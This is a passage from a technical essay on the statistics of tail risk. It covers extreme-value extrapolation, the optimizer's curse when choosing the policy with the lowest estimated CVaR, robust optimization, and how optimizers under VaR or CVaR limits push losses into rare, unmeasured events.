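|---|---|---|---|---|
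| Fréchet | 189 | 182 (69) | 182 (21) | 189 (19) |
| Half-t | 157 | 176 (765) | 146 (23) | 160 (17) |
| Burr, ρ = −0.25 | 125 | 121 (64) | 236 (134) | 90 (49) |

The corrected fit had the lowest root-mean-square error on all 15 distributions. The uncorrected fit was too low on average for 12 of them, by 1.5% to 7%, and the correction removed most of that shortfall. The other three were Burr distributions with ρ close to zero, and there the method overcorrected. The uncorrected estimates were 25% to 89% too high, and the corrected ones were 18% to 28% too low. Root-mean-square error treats overestimates and underestimates equally, but underestimates are worse for someone guarding against understated risk. On these three distributions the sample average was only 2% to 3% too low on average, although it varied far more from sample to sample.

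The 95% confidence intervals for CVaR had the same weakness. They contained the true value in 93% to 95% of samples for most distributions, but in only 73% for the Burr distribution in the table.

As a safeguard, the procedure also rejects any threshold at which the fitted ξ is above 0.9, and uses the sample average if no threshold remains. It used this fallback in at most 4 of 1,000 samples of 5,000 losses. But if the tail were so heavy that the true ξ was 1 or more, the CVaR would be infinite and the fallback would still give a finite estimate.

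All of this assumes that losses come independently from one fixed distribution, but financial markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. In *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall*, Martins-Filho, Yao and Torero (2016) first estimate how the mean and variance of a return depend on recent returns and other conditions, without assuming a formula for either. They then remove these effects, fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the remaining shocks, and rescale the result to current conditions. Their proofs require ξ to be below 1/4, but they acknowledge that many financial series appear to have a ξ of 1/2 or more.

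### The assumption that no data can check

Every method so far assumes that the tail beyond the data follows the same pattern as the observed tail. Blanchet and Murthy quote a textbook by the statistician Stuart Coles, who wrote that the use of such models in extrapolation "is based on unverifiable assumptions". Coles added that the usual measures of uncertainty are lower bounds, because they leave out the possibility that the model is wrong.

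The limit theorems guarantee a good approximation to the tail above some high enough threshold, but that threshold may be higher than every loss in the sample.

A mixture of two kinds of loss shows how this makes the fit fail. Suppose a controller's ordinary losses have exactly the tail in the worked example, with 5% of losses above 10, a scale of 5 and ξ = 0.2, but one run in 100,000 fails with a loss of 1,000,000, as with the shortcut controller. These failures contribute 10 to the expected loss, which adds 10/0.001 = 10,000 to the CVaR at α = 0.001, so the true CVaR is about 10,050.

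A sample of 1,000 runs will almost certainly contain none of these failures, and the fit then gives an estimate of around 53. Goodness-of-fit tests don't detect the problem, because the observed excesses follow the model exactly. With 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing no failure is still 90%, but the standard error of ξ falls from 0.17 to 0.05, so the confidence interval narrows around a value that is nearly 190 times too low.

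If a failure does occur, the fit errs in the other direction. One loss of 1,000,000 among 50 otherwise typical losses above the threshold raises the fitted shape from 0.2 to about 1.15, which makes the estimated CVaR infinite. The generalized Pareto distribution cannot represent a moderate tail with a separate cluster of disasters far beyond it.

A fit can fail even when the second kind of loss is common. Blanchet and Murthy simulated 2,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.1 and added 50 to every loss above 5, which affected about one loss in six. The true quantile at α = 0.001 is about 584, but for most block lengths the 95% confidence interval lay far below that value. Blanchet and Murthy suggest that the sudden jump in the block maxima, from below 5 to above 55, caused the failure. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the losses above a threshold did not remove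 the instability.

Whether there is a failure mode that the sample missed therefore depends on the system that produces the losses. An engineer may know that a dam has a second way to fail, or that a controller has never run in certain conditions. Researchers who forecast rare behavior in language models from more frequent behavior also assume that the far tail continues the pattern of the observed tail.

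### Worst-case extrapolation

An analyst can instead compute the worst tail compatible with the data and some weaker assumption, rather than look for the best-fitting one. Lam and Mottet assume only that the probability density is convex beyond a threshold, meaning it falls more and more gently. The tails of the normal, exponential and Pareto distributions have this property. The analyst sets the threshold where data are still reasonably plentiful, then estimates the density and its slope at that point and the share of losses beyond it. An algorithm then searches the convex tails that match these estimates for the one that maximizes a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a loss in some range.

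They compared this method with the generalized Pareto fit on 100 samples of 200 lognormal observations each. The target was the probability of a value falling in a range that usually contained few or no observations. For ranges from 4–5 up to 9–10, the 95% intervals from the generalized Pareto fit contained the true probability in 37% to 62% of samples, depending on the range. The worst-case bound was valid in 94% to 100% of samples.

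The drawback of the worst-case bound is its width. The average bound was about five times the true probability for the range 4–5 and about 660 times for the range 9–10. For 9–10, the average upper limit from the generalized Pareto fit was about 30 times the true probability.

The worked example shows why the bound loosens so quickly. Suppose the density, slope and tail share at u = 10 are known exactly and match the fit with ξ = 0.2. A convex density cannot fall faster than its initial slope, so at least 2.1% of runs must have losses between 10 and about 14. A convex tail can spread the remaining 2.9% arbitrarily far out. The worst-case probability of a loss above 100 is therefore 2.9%, while the fitted curve gives 0.0024%. The worst-case probability of a loss above a million is also 2.9%, and the worst-case CVaR is infinite.

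The method is therefore most useful when losses are capped. The insurance contract in the fire example pays at most 150 million kroner, so its worst-case expected payout is finite.

Convexity is an assumption about the far tail. Lam and Mottet say that it excludes "surprising" bumps in the density, and a separate failure mode produces such a bump. In the mixture above, the bound of 2.9% would still exceed the failure rate of 1 in 100,000, but only because the bound is so loose.

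Blanchet and Murthy start instead from a fitted extreme-value distribution and take the worst case over all distributions within a set distance of it. (Blanchet, He and Murthy (2020) published a later version under the same title.) They measure the distance of a candidate P from the fitted distribution Q by the Rényi divergence of order r:

D(P, Q) = log E_Q[(dP/dQ)^r] / (r − 1)

Here dP/dQ is the ratio of the two probability densities, and E_Q is the expected value under Q. A higher order penalizes a candidate more heavily when it assigns some region much more probability than the fit does. As r approaches 1, the measure becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual choice in this kind of analysis.

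For r above 1, they prove that the worst-case tail has shape ξ · r/(r − 1), however small the permitted distance. At r = 2 the shape doubles, so a fitted ξ of 0.5 becomes 1 and the worst-case CVaR is infinite. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, some distributions within even a tiny distance of a Pareto tail have an infinite mean. They call such worst cases "neither useful nor interesting".

With r = 2 the bounds can be fairly tight. Blanchet and Murthy used 48 years of rainfall records from south-west England to estimate the daily rainfall that occurs about once in 100 years. The fitted distribution of annual maxima gave 98.6 mm, with a 95% margin of 17.7 mm. The worst case was about 132 mm, a third higher. A generalized Pareto fit, another standard method, gives 106.3 mm with a margin of 40.7 mm on the same records, so the worst case lies inside its confidence interval.

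A bound this tight does not cover the unsampled failure mode. Under the tail with ξ = 0.2, the probability of a loss above 1,000,000 is about 5 × 10^(−25). A mixture that raises this probability to 1 in 100,000 has an order-2 divergence of about 33 from the fit, far more than the 0.05 that Blanchet and Murthy estimated from the rainfall data. Its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the fit is only about 0.0004, so a Kullback-Leibler neighborhood of radius 0.05 includes it, but that neighborhood also includes tails with infinite CVaR. In addition, the permitted distance is estimated from the observed data, so a failure mode absent from the sample does not enlarge it.

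## Theory of selection: what happens when the lowest estimate wins

Suppose a designer must choose between two policies. The safe policy costs 10 on every run, and the designer knows this in advance, perhaps because a contract fixes the price. The risky policy costs 9 on most runs, but one run in 1,000 costs 10,000. At α = 0.05, the safe policy's CVaR is 10. The worst 5% of the risky policy's runs are the 0.1% that cost 10,000 and another 4.9% that cost 9, so its CVaR is (0.001 × 10,000 + 0.049 × 9) / 0.05, or about 209. The risky policy also costs more on average, about 19 per run.

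The designer doesn't know the failure rate, so they run the risky policy 100 times and pick whichever policy has the lower estimated CVaR. The chance that none of the 100 runs fails is 0.999^100, or about 90%. In that case, the estimate for the risky policy is 9, and the designer picks it. If one run fails, the estimate jumps to about 2,007, and the designer picks the safe policy.

The estimate averages 209 across samples with and without failures, which is almost exactly right. But the designer adopts the risky policy only when its estimate is 9. Over many such choices, the chosen policy's estimated risk averages 9.1, while its actual risk averages about 190.

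### Why the winner's estimate is too low

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, even if the estimate for each option is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof, which carries over to losses as follows. Let R be a policy's true tail risk and R̂ its estimate. Let w be the winner, which has the lowest estimate, and b the policy with the lowest true risk. Then

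R_w − R̂_w ≥ R_b − R̂_w ≥ R_b − R̂_b

The first inequality holds because no policy has a lower true risk than b, and the second because no policy has a lower estimate than w. If the estimate for b is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's expected risk gap cannot be negative. It is positive if there is any chance that the best policy does not get the lowest estimate. The empirical CVaR is biased low even for a fixed policy, so the right-hand side is positive on average and the winner's expected gap is at least as large.

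Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, proved a related result for a solver that minimizes an average over n sampled scenarios. The expected value of the minimum it finds is never above the true minimum, and the gap between the two shrinks or stays the same as n grows. They explain that a solver given only some of the possible scenarios has inside information, because it doesn't have to hedge against the rest. The result holds for a set of policies of any shape and for any unbiased estimate of each policy's cost.

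The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula turns CVaR minimization into a problem of this type, with the policy and the threshold chosen together. The theorem therefore covers both the bias from selecting a policy and the bias of a fixed policy, which is also an optimizer's curse, with thresholds as the candidates.

The best achievable CVaR (10 in the example) therefore lies between the chosen policy's average perceived risk (9.1) and its average actual risk (190).

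### How the gap grows with the number of candidates

Suppose several policies have the same true risk, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard error s. Smith and Winkler's calculations give an average gap between the true risk and the lowest estimate of 0.85s for three policies and 1.54s for ten. For 100 policies, the gap is about 2.5s. If 100 policies all have a CVaR of 20 and the standard error is 2, the lowest estimate averages about 15.

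For large K, the gap grows like s√(2 ln K). The lowest of K errors typically lies at the level that any one error has a 1/K chance of falling below. The chance that a normal error lies more than x standard errors below zero falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), and setting this equal to 1/K gives x = √(2 ln K). For realistic numbers of candidates, the formula overestimates the gap. It gives 3.0s for K = 100 and 5.3s for a million, where the actual average is 4.9s. Going from 100 candidates to a million doesn't quite double the gap.

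The average gap is largest when the policies' true risks are equal, because differences between them make the best policy more likely to win. With three policies whose true risks are one standard error apart, the gap falls to 0.54s. At two standard errors apart, the best policy wins 92% of the time, but the average gap is still 0.21s. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error, which had produced values of 0.22s and 0.05s in the original paper.

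Correlated errors also shrink the gap, because an error that all candidates share cannot affect which one wins. If every pair of errors has the same positive correlation ρ, the average gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A tester can correlate the errors by running every candidate on the same scenarios. However, the winner's estimate still contains the shared error. For example, if none of the scenarios triggers a failure, all the estimates are too low.

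When losses are heavy-tailed, the largest errors in the empirical CVaR are overestimates, and a policy with a huge overestimate is not selected. Underestimates are limited because the estimate can't fall below the smallest possible loss. For the Pareto losses with tail index 1.5, selection adds little to the understatement because most of it is present before selection. The true CVaR at α = 0.001 is 300, and the median estimate from 100 runs is 28. The lowest of ten such estimates has a median of 11, and the lowest of 100 has a median of 7.5.

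If the errors had a power tail on the low side, with index a, the gap would instead grow like K^(1/a). With a = 2, a hundred times as many candidates would make the gap ten times as large.

Selection also favors heavy tails over light ones. A policy with exponential losses and a mean of 37.9 has the same CVaR of 300 at α = 0.001 as the Pareto policy. But its median estimate from 100 runs is 189, compared with 28 for the Pareto policy. The Pareto policy would have the lower estimate in about 96% of such comparisons.

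In the safe-and-risky example, adding more risky candidates hardly changes the size of the gap, which is about 200 whenever a risky policy wins with a clean record. It does raise the chance that this happens:

| Runs per candidate | One risky candidate wins | One of 20 risky candidates wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | almost certain |
| 1,000 | 37% | almost certain |
| 3,000 | 5% | 64% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 5% |

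A risky policy has a probability of about e^(−0.001n) of keeping a clean record after n runs. To keep the chance of a wrong choice near 5% with K candidates, n must be about 1,000 × ln(K/0.05), which is 3,000 runs for one candidate and 6,000 runs each for twenty. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 2,300 runs per candidate.

These figures assume the candidates' test results are independent. If all twenty fail under the same rare condition and the tester uses the same 3,000 scenarios for each, they all pass or all fail, and the chance of a wrong choice remains 5%.

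### Held-out data

The standard remedy is to run the winner again on fresh data. This works well for the 100 policies with a CVaR of 20. The winner's first estimate averages 15, but its estimate on fresh data averages 20 if the errors are unbiased. Mak and colleagues use fresh scenarios in this way to estimate the cost of a chosen solution.

Fresh data remove the selection bias for the risky policy in the same technical sense, since the new estimate averages 209 over many repetitions. But a fresh test of 100 runs misses the catastrophe 90% of the time and gives an estimate of 9 again. The risky policy passes both tests with probability 82%, which is also its chance of passing a single test of 200 runs, so the held-out test helps detect the catastrophe exactly as much as another 100 runs of the original test would.

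The remedy also requires that the held-out data play no part in choosing the policy. In *cross-fitting*, a common technique, a model makes predictions only for data it was not trained on. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark study of policies that decide which people receive a limited treatment, tests what happens when an analyst cross-fits the prediction model but keeps a policy chosen on the full data. The standard estimate still overstated the policy's value by 6.9% on one dataset and 23.6% on another. The policy had selected people whose recorded outcomes were high partly by chance, and the estimate included that luck because it uses recorded outcomes to correct the model's predictions.

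To evaluate a policy honestly, the analyst must repeat the whole procedure, choosing a policy on one part of the data and scoring it on another. This estimates the average value of the procedure, which is not quite the same as the value of the policy the analyst will use. The benchmark measures average outcomes rather than tail risk, but letting the scoring data influence the choice of policy would also affect an estimate of CVaR.

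Other corrections adjust for the noise in each estimate. Andrews and Kitagawa derive confidence intervals and median-unbiased estimates that remain valid for an option selected because it scored well. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) accounts for noise when choosing a policy, by trading off the policy's predicted value against its z-score (the estimated improvement divided by its standard error).

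A z-score does not help with the risky policy. After 100 clean runs, every observed loss is 9, so the sample variance is zero and the improvement of 1 over the safe policy looks infinitely significant. Any method that estimates the noise from the spread of the sample has the same problem here.

### Combining the estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior belief about the policy's risk. The designer then chooses the policy with the lowest posterior mean, which is the average risk given both the prior and the data. If the prior and the model of the errors are correct, this removes the expected disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that the designer needs a source for these probability distributions.

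The example shows how much depends on them. Suppose the designer thinks there is a 50% chance that the cheap policy has the failure mode, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and a 50% chance that it always costs 9. A clean test of 100 runs lowers the probability of the failure mode only to 47.5%, because a flawed policy usually passes too. The posterior mean of the CVaR is then about 104, so the designer keeps the safe policy.

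The posterior mean falls below 10 only if the designer's prior probability was below about 1 in 180. A designer that confident would adopt the policy after a clean test, and one with a prior much above this would reject it. The decision depends almost entirely on the prior, which is reasonable because 100 clean runs provide very little information about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Upper confidence bounds

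A more cautious designer could compare upper confidence limits instead of estimates. After 100 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the risky policy's failure rate is about 3%. With a loss cap of 10,000, the upper limit on the policy's CVaR is about 5,900, so the designer rejects the policy.

The same rule rejects a harmless policy whose loss is 9 on every run. That policy would need about 600,000 clean runs before its upper limit fell below 10.

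The safe policy wins this comparison only because the designer knows its cost without testing. If both policies had an unknown failure rate and each had passed 100 runs, both limits would be about 5,900. The risky policy's limit would be slightly lower because its ordinary cost is 9 instead of 10. The limit adds almost the same allowance to every policy with a clean record, so it does not change their ranking.

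With many candidates, the bounds must also hold for all of them at once. For twenty candidates, the usual adjustment divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 20. The limit on the failure rate after 100 clean runs then rises to 5.8%, which is more than the tail fraction. The limit on CVaR therefore equals the cap of 10,000, so the test provides no information about the tail.

### Distributionally robust optimization

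Distributionally robust optimization minimizes the worst-case risk over a set of distributions near the observed sample, rather than the risk in the sample. Whether this protects against a catastrophe absent from the sample depends on which distributions the set includes.

A common choice is a ball around the sample, containing every distribution within a given Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of it. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) points out that the standard version of this ball contains only distributions that reweight the observed outcomes. After 100 clean runs, every such distribution puts all its weight on a loss of 9, so the worst-case CVaR is 9 whatever the radius. Reweighting can help only if the sample contains a failure. Another version allows losses outside the sample, but its worst case is infinite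 if losses have no cap.

Wasserstein balls use a distance that measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. In the type-1 version, moving a probability m by a distance d contributes m × d to a total that cannot exceed the radius ε. Starting from the clean sample, an adversary can raise the CVaR by moving a small probability from 9 to 10,000. The worst-case CVaR is then 9 + ε/0.05, or 9 + 20ε, for radii up to about 500. Any radius above 0.05 is enough to reject the risky policy.

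The risky policy's true distribution has 0.001 of its probability at a distance of 9,991, so a radius of 9.99 just includes it. The worst-case CVaR at that radius is 209, which happens to equal the true value. But the harmless policy's worst case is also 209. A tested safe policy has a worst case of 210 under the same ball, so the designer again chooses the risky policy over it.

In most applications, the ball surrounds the distribution of uncertain inputs, such as rainfall or asset returns, and a model converts the inputs into losses. The penalty then varies between policies. Sadana and colleagues show that, for their risk measure and a loss that is linear in the inputs, robust optimization with the type-∞ ball described below minimizes the sample risk plus ε times a measure of the policy's sensitivity to the inputs. This can distinguish a fragile policy from a sturdy one before either has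 failed, but it depends on the model correctly predicting losses for inputs that no one has observed. If the loss of 10,000 comes from a mechanism missing from the model, changing the inputs will not reveal it.

The type of Wasserstein ball also matters. Sadana and colleagues study entropic risk, a measure defined as

(1/θ) log E[e^(θX)]

where θ > 0 sets the degree of risk aversion. Because it weights losses exponentially, moving even a tiny probability far enough into the tail makes the risk enormous. They prove that the worst case is infinite for every finite type of Wasserstein ball when losses are unbounded, so they use the type-∞ ball, which limits how far each observed scenario can move. Its worst case is finite, and for many loss functions a solver can find it with convex optimization.

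If each scenario can move only a limited distance, the ball no longer allows for a rare, very large loss, which is what helped in the example. A type-∞ ball of radius 5 around the clean losses allows a loss of up to 14 on every run, but it doesn't allow a loss of 10,000 on one run in 1,000. A radius large enough to allow that loss would allow it on every run. This kind of ball therefore protects against inaccuracies in the observed scenarios but gives little protection against an unobserved scenario far from them.

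The designer also has to choose the radius, usually by cross-validation. For each candidate radius, the designer optimizes on part of the data and measures the risk on the rest, then picks the radius with the lowest measured risk. If all the data are clean, validation gives no reason to choose a larger radius. Sadana and colleagues prove that even with more informative data, K-fold cross-validation understates entropic risk on average for each radius, and they designed a correction.

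### A bias-aware bootstrap

The empirical entropic risk of a fixed policy is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. An ordinary bootstrap can't fully correct this, because it resamples only observed losses. Sadana and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the losses and draw many samples of the original size from it. They know the exact risk of the fitted distribution, so they can calculate how far each sample's estimate falls short. They then add the median shortfall to the original estimate.

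The correction depends on the fitted distribution having a realistic tail. They use a mixture of normal distributions, but an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit mostly matches the bulk of the data and leaves the corrected risk too low. Their two "bias-aware" fits give the tail more attention:

- Risk matching divides the losses into groups and calculates the entropic risk of each group. It then adjusts the mixture until groups drawn from it have a similar spread of risks.
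- Extreme matching takes the largest loss in each group and finds a normal distribution whose maxima look similar. This makes up half of the mixture, and the other half is a single point that keeps the overall mean correct.

These corrections were tested on three hypothetical projects whose losses were 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 times the same random quantity. In 1,000 simulated samples of 10,000 losses each, the existing estimators considerably understated the risk of the two larger projects. Most of them would have led to choosing the largest project, while the corrected estimates would have led to choosing the smallest. Risk matching removed much of the bias, and extreme matching tended to overestimate the risk.

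Leave-one-out cross-validation, which also holds out each loss in turn, gave estimates that were too high on average in this test. But more than 75% of them were below the true risk, and a few very large overestimates raised the average.

A second experiment tested the correction under optimization. A simulated insurer chose how much coverage to offer five households with correlated losses, and what premiums to charge. It used the type-∞ ball with twenty candidate radii. Over 100 simulated datasets, ordinary five-fold cross-validation usually picked too small a radius, which led to premiums too low for the coverage. Correcting the validation scores led to larger radii and lower entropic risk on a million fresh scenarios. The results were close to those of an "oracle" that chose the radius using the test scenarios.

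This is good evidence that correcting the estimate can improve the choice as well as the reported risk, but it comes entirely from simulations with fairly light tails. The theory requires the chance of a large loss to fall exponentially, and quickly enough relative to the degree of risk aversion. A power-law tail would make the entropic risk infinite. Sadana and colleagues suggest that the method could be adapted to CVaR, but they do not test this.

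The procedure also picks the lowest of twenty corrected scores, so some selection bias can remain. It also doesn't correct the risky policy's estimate after a test with no large losses. Any distribution fitted to 100 losses of exactly 9 is a single point at 9, so samples from it show no shortfall to correct. The estimated entropic risk stays at 9, while the true value at θ = 1 is about 9,993.

### Sampling rare conditions on purpose

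A tester who controls the test conditions can try to make the failure appear more often. Deo and Murthy describe importance sampling, in which the tester draws scenarios from a distribution that makes severe losses more common, then weights each result by the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The weights keep the estimate of average excess loss unbiased at any fixed threshold.

Suppose the risky policy fails only under a condition that occurs in one run out of 1,000. A test of 100 ordinary runs would miss the failure about 90% of the time. If the tester produces the condition in half of the runs, the test is almost certain to find the failure. The 100 runs will include about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.002. With the threshold at 9, the estimated CVaR is 9 + (50 × 0.002 × 9,991) / (100 × 0.05), or about 209.

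This works because the tester knows which condition to produce and how often it occurs in normal use. Deo and Murthy also stress that a good sampling distribution depends on the policy, so they describe methods that update the distribution as the optimizer changes its decision. A test designed around an old policy's failures may rarely produce the conditions under which a new policy fails.

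## Theory of model error: where an optimum places the losses

Many optimizers can choose the conditions in which they incur losses, whereas a designer who selects from a fixed list of policies has to accept the losses that come with whichever one they pick. A trader can combine options to lose almost any chosen amount in each state of the market, and training can shift a controller's failures from common conditions to rare ones. Where the optimizer places its losses then depends on which losses the risk measure counts.

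Embrechts and colleagues study an investor who must raise a fixed sum by accepting possible losses and who knows the market only through a model. Other people pay the investor for protection against these losses, and market prices determine how much each one is worth. The investor chooses how much to lose in each market outcome so as to minimize VaR or CVaR. Embrechts and colleagues solve this problem with no limit on losses, with a fixed maximum loss, and for an investor who already faces a risk and can shed part of it but cannot add to it.

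### The VaR optimum

Suppose a promise to pay 1 in the worst share s of market outcomes sells for √s. (These prices are invented, but insurance against bad markets usually costs more than its expected payout.) A promise that covers the worst 5% of outcomes then sells for 0.22, although its expected payout is 0.05. The investor has to raise 30 by selling such promises, and no loss may exceed 100. The simplest way is to promise 30 in every outcome, which gives a VaR and a CVaR of 30.

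An investor who minimizes VaR at α = 0.05 instead promises to pay 100 in the worst 5% of outcomes, which raises 22.4. Raising the remaining 7.6 requires a loss of only 9.8 in all other outcomes, so the VaR is 9.8.

If the maximum loss is fixed and the VaR cannot be reduced to zero, an investor who minimizes VaR always takes the largest allowed loss on an event of probability α and a small constant loss elsewhere. The event consists of the outcomes where protection sells for the most. An investor who starts with a risk keeps all of it on an event of probability α and caps it elsewhere. With no limit on losses there is no optimum, because the investor can always sell more protection against tail outcomes and use the proceeds to lower the VaR further.

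The loss jumps from 9.8 to 100 exactly at the quantile. If the worst outcomes have a true probability of 5.1% instead of 5%, the actual VaR is 100, and the risk gap is about 90.

### Why CVaR does better in the same problems

Under CVaR, an investor can also gain by selling protection against extreme outcomes, but CVaR rises with the size of the loss. Adding one unit of loss to a rare event raises CVaR by the event's probability divided by α, or 20 times the probability at α = 0.05. The investor therefore gains only where protection sells for more than about 20 times its expected cost. At the example prices, only protection against the worst 0.064% of outcomes sells for that much. The CVaR optimum is a loss of 100 in those outcomes and 28.2 in all others.

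The last column of the table shows the actual risk if the model understates the probability of the large loss by 0.1 percentage points.

| Investor minimizes | Largest allowed loss | Optimal position | Perceived risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | 100 | 100 in 5% of outcomes, otherwise 9.8 | 9.8 | 100 |
| CVaR | 100 | 100 in 0.064% of outcomes, otherwise 28.2 | 29.1 | 30.5 |
| CVaR | 10,000 | 10,000 in 0.0009% of outcomes, otherwise 0 | 1.8 | 202 |

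Embrechts and colleagues call a risk measure robust in a given problem if the actual risk of some optimal position approaches its perceived risk as the true model approaches the assumed one. They prove that VaR is not robust in any of the three problems, under mild conditions and for all the usual ways of measuring the distance between models. CVaR is generally robust in all three. The optimal positions under VaR and CVaR look similar, and each has a jump. But CVaR includes the size of the loss beyond the jump, so a small error in the probability of that loss changes CVaR only a little.

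Robustness in this sense concerns only very small errors and doesn't limit the gap for an error of a given size. In the last row of the table, for example, the investor may lose up to 10,000, and the same error of 0.1 percentage points multiplies the CVaR by more than 100. The gap grows in proportion to the largest loss the optimizer can create.

The theorems for CVaR also have conditions. With no limit on losses, a CVaR optimum exists only if no protection sells for more than 1/α times its expected cost, and a constant loss is then optimal. For the investor who starts with a risk, the result does not cover model errors that add an enormous loss with a tiny probability, such as an unsampled failure mode. Embrechts and colleagues warn that anyone who minimizes CVaR on historical data has to assume there are no such errors, and that the result may otherwise be as problematic as with VaR.

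They also examine whether distributionally robust optimization repairs VaR. In one version of the problem with a maximum loss, the investor minimizes the worst VaR over shifts of up to ε in the market variable. The jump in the optimal position then lies ε further into the tail. This makes VaR robust, but the position still has a large loss with a small probability, now just beyond the safety margin.

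### The opposite result for a fixed position

Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that CVaR is less robust than VaR when both are estimated from historical data. They treat risk measurement as a two-step procedure, estimating the loss distribution and then computing a summary of it. The procedure is robust if a small change in the distribution that generates the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates.

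The empirical CVaR does badly by this standard. Adding a single loss of 1,000,000 to 1,000 ordinary runs raises it by about 20,000 at α = 0.05, while the empirical quantile moves by at most one place in the ranking. *What is the best risk measure in practice* (2013), a comparison of common measures, reports Cont and colleagues' finding that the empirical CVaR at α = 0.01 is much more sensitive than a CVaR computed from a fitted normal or Laplace distribution. Cont and colleagues also find a general conflict between robustness and subadditivity, the requirement that combining two positions never increases their total risk.

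In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) extend the negative result to a wide class of measures that includes CVaR. They move a share ε of the probability to a fixed loss κ. However small ε is, a large enough κ can raise the CVaR by any amount, whereas VaR barely changes if ε is below α. For example, the shortcut controller's rare failures raise its CVaR from zero to 200 but leave its VaR at zero.

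As with truncation, whether this is a defect depends on whether the extreme observation is a recording error or a real failure. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors consider CVaR's sensitivity an advantage. Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, argue that the classical definition of robustness does not suit risk measurement. They replace its yes-or-no test with an index that reflects the trade-off between robustness and tail sensitivity.

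Cont and colleagues study how much a risk estimate changes when the data change but the position doesn't. Embrechts and colleagues study how far actual risk departs from perceived risk once someone has optimized the position. VaR can be robust in the first sense but not the second, because it is stable for most loss distributions but unstable when the quantile jumps at the chosen tail probability. If losses are exponential with mean 1, there is no jump, and raising the tail probability from 5% to 5.1% moves VaR only from 3.00 to 2.98. An optimizer that minimizes VaR creates such a jump. The result of Embrechts and colleagues is therefore the relevant one for a system trained against its own risk estimate.

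### A trader who does not pay for the worst losses

Even a correctly computed CVaR can fail to restrain someone who does not bear the full loss. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, consider a trader who keeps a share of the gains but can lose no more than a job and a reputation. Such a trader cares little whether a disaster costs the bank one million or one billion. Shareholders of a limited-liability company are in a similar position.

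Suppose a risk manager requires the trader's CVaR at α = 0.05 to be zero or less. The trader builds a position that gains 1 in almost every outcome but loses 4,999 on an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The worst 5% of outcomes contain this event and another 4.999% in which the position gains 1. The expected loss from the event is 0.04999, and the gains in the rest of the worst 5% exactly offset it, so the CVaR is zero.

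The trader can also receive money for taking the position. At the example prices, a promise to pay 4,999 on that event sells for 15.8, while a gain of 1 in all other outcomes costs just under 1. The trader can then multiply the position by a million. Its CVaR stays at zero and its cost stays negative. It gains a million almost every time, but the rare loss is now about five billion.

*The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2020) defines a ρ-arbitrage, where ρ is the risk measure, as a portfolio that costs nothing or less, has a measured risk of zero or less, and has some chance of a gain. Unlike a true arbitrage, it can lose money. Armstrong and Brigo trace the failure of risk limits to positive homogeneity, the property that doubling a position doubles its measured risk. A trader can therefore keep doubling a position with zero measured risk without ever reaching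 the limit. They prove that in a market where anyone can trade unlimited amounts at fixed prices, a CVaR limit fails to constrain a risk-neutral trader with limited liability if and only if such a portfolio exists.

In a complete market, where traders can buy any pattern of payoffs, the portfolio exists if some outcomes have a price of at least 1/α times their probability. Embrechts and colleagues' CVaR problem stops having a solution at essentially the same threshold. In the Black-Scholes model, the standard model for pricing options, some outcomes exceed the threshold however high it is, so CVaR limits fail at every α unless the stock's expected return equals the risk-free rate.

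Real markets are less flexible. If a trader can hold only assets with normally distributed returns, a ρ-arbitrage at α = 1% would require an expected excess return of 2.67 times the standard deviation, which Armstrong and Brigo consider unrealistic over a year or less. They also looked for ρ-arbitrages in exchange-traded options on the S&P 500 index, using bid and ask prices for the week of 10 February 2014. Under a model fitted to the index's past returns, the smallest α at which they found one ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39%, depending on the day and the simulation run. Under a second model, fitted to the option prices, it was below 0.01% on all five days. A larger α makes the condition easier to meet, so limits at α = 5% would have failed under both models. The calculation assumes that the trader can scale up without moving prices, which no real trader can do indefinitely.

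Armstrong and Brigo propose limiting an expected penalty that grows faster than the loss. The average squared loss of the position above is about 250, and it rises a hundredfold each time the position grows tenfold, so any fixed limit eventually restricts the position's size. But this remedy makes estimation harder, because the average squared loss would be zero in a test that misses the event.

### Empirical CVaR as a quantile in disguise

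CVaR's advantage over VaR depends on counting losses beyond the quantile, but the empirical CVaR can count only losses in the sample. When the worst share it averages over amounts to one run or less, the empirical CVaR equals the largest observed loss. That loss is itself an empirical quantile, so it is as insensitive as VaR to losses further out.

Even with a few tail observations, an optimizer can exploit the lack of data beyond the worst one. Suppose the investor who must raise 30, with losses capped at 100, knows the market only from 100 past outcomes. For simplicity, let the position have one large loss beyond some level of severity and a constant loss below it. Minimizing the empirical CVaR at α = 0.05 puts the loss of 100 just beyond the worst outcome in the sample, where it adds nothing to the empirical CVaR.

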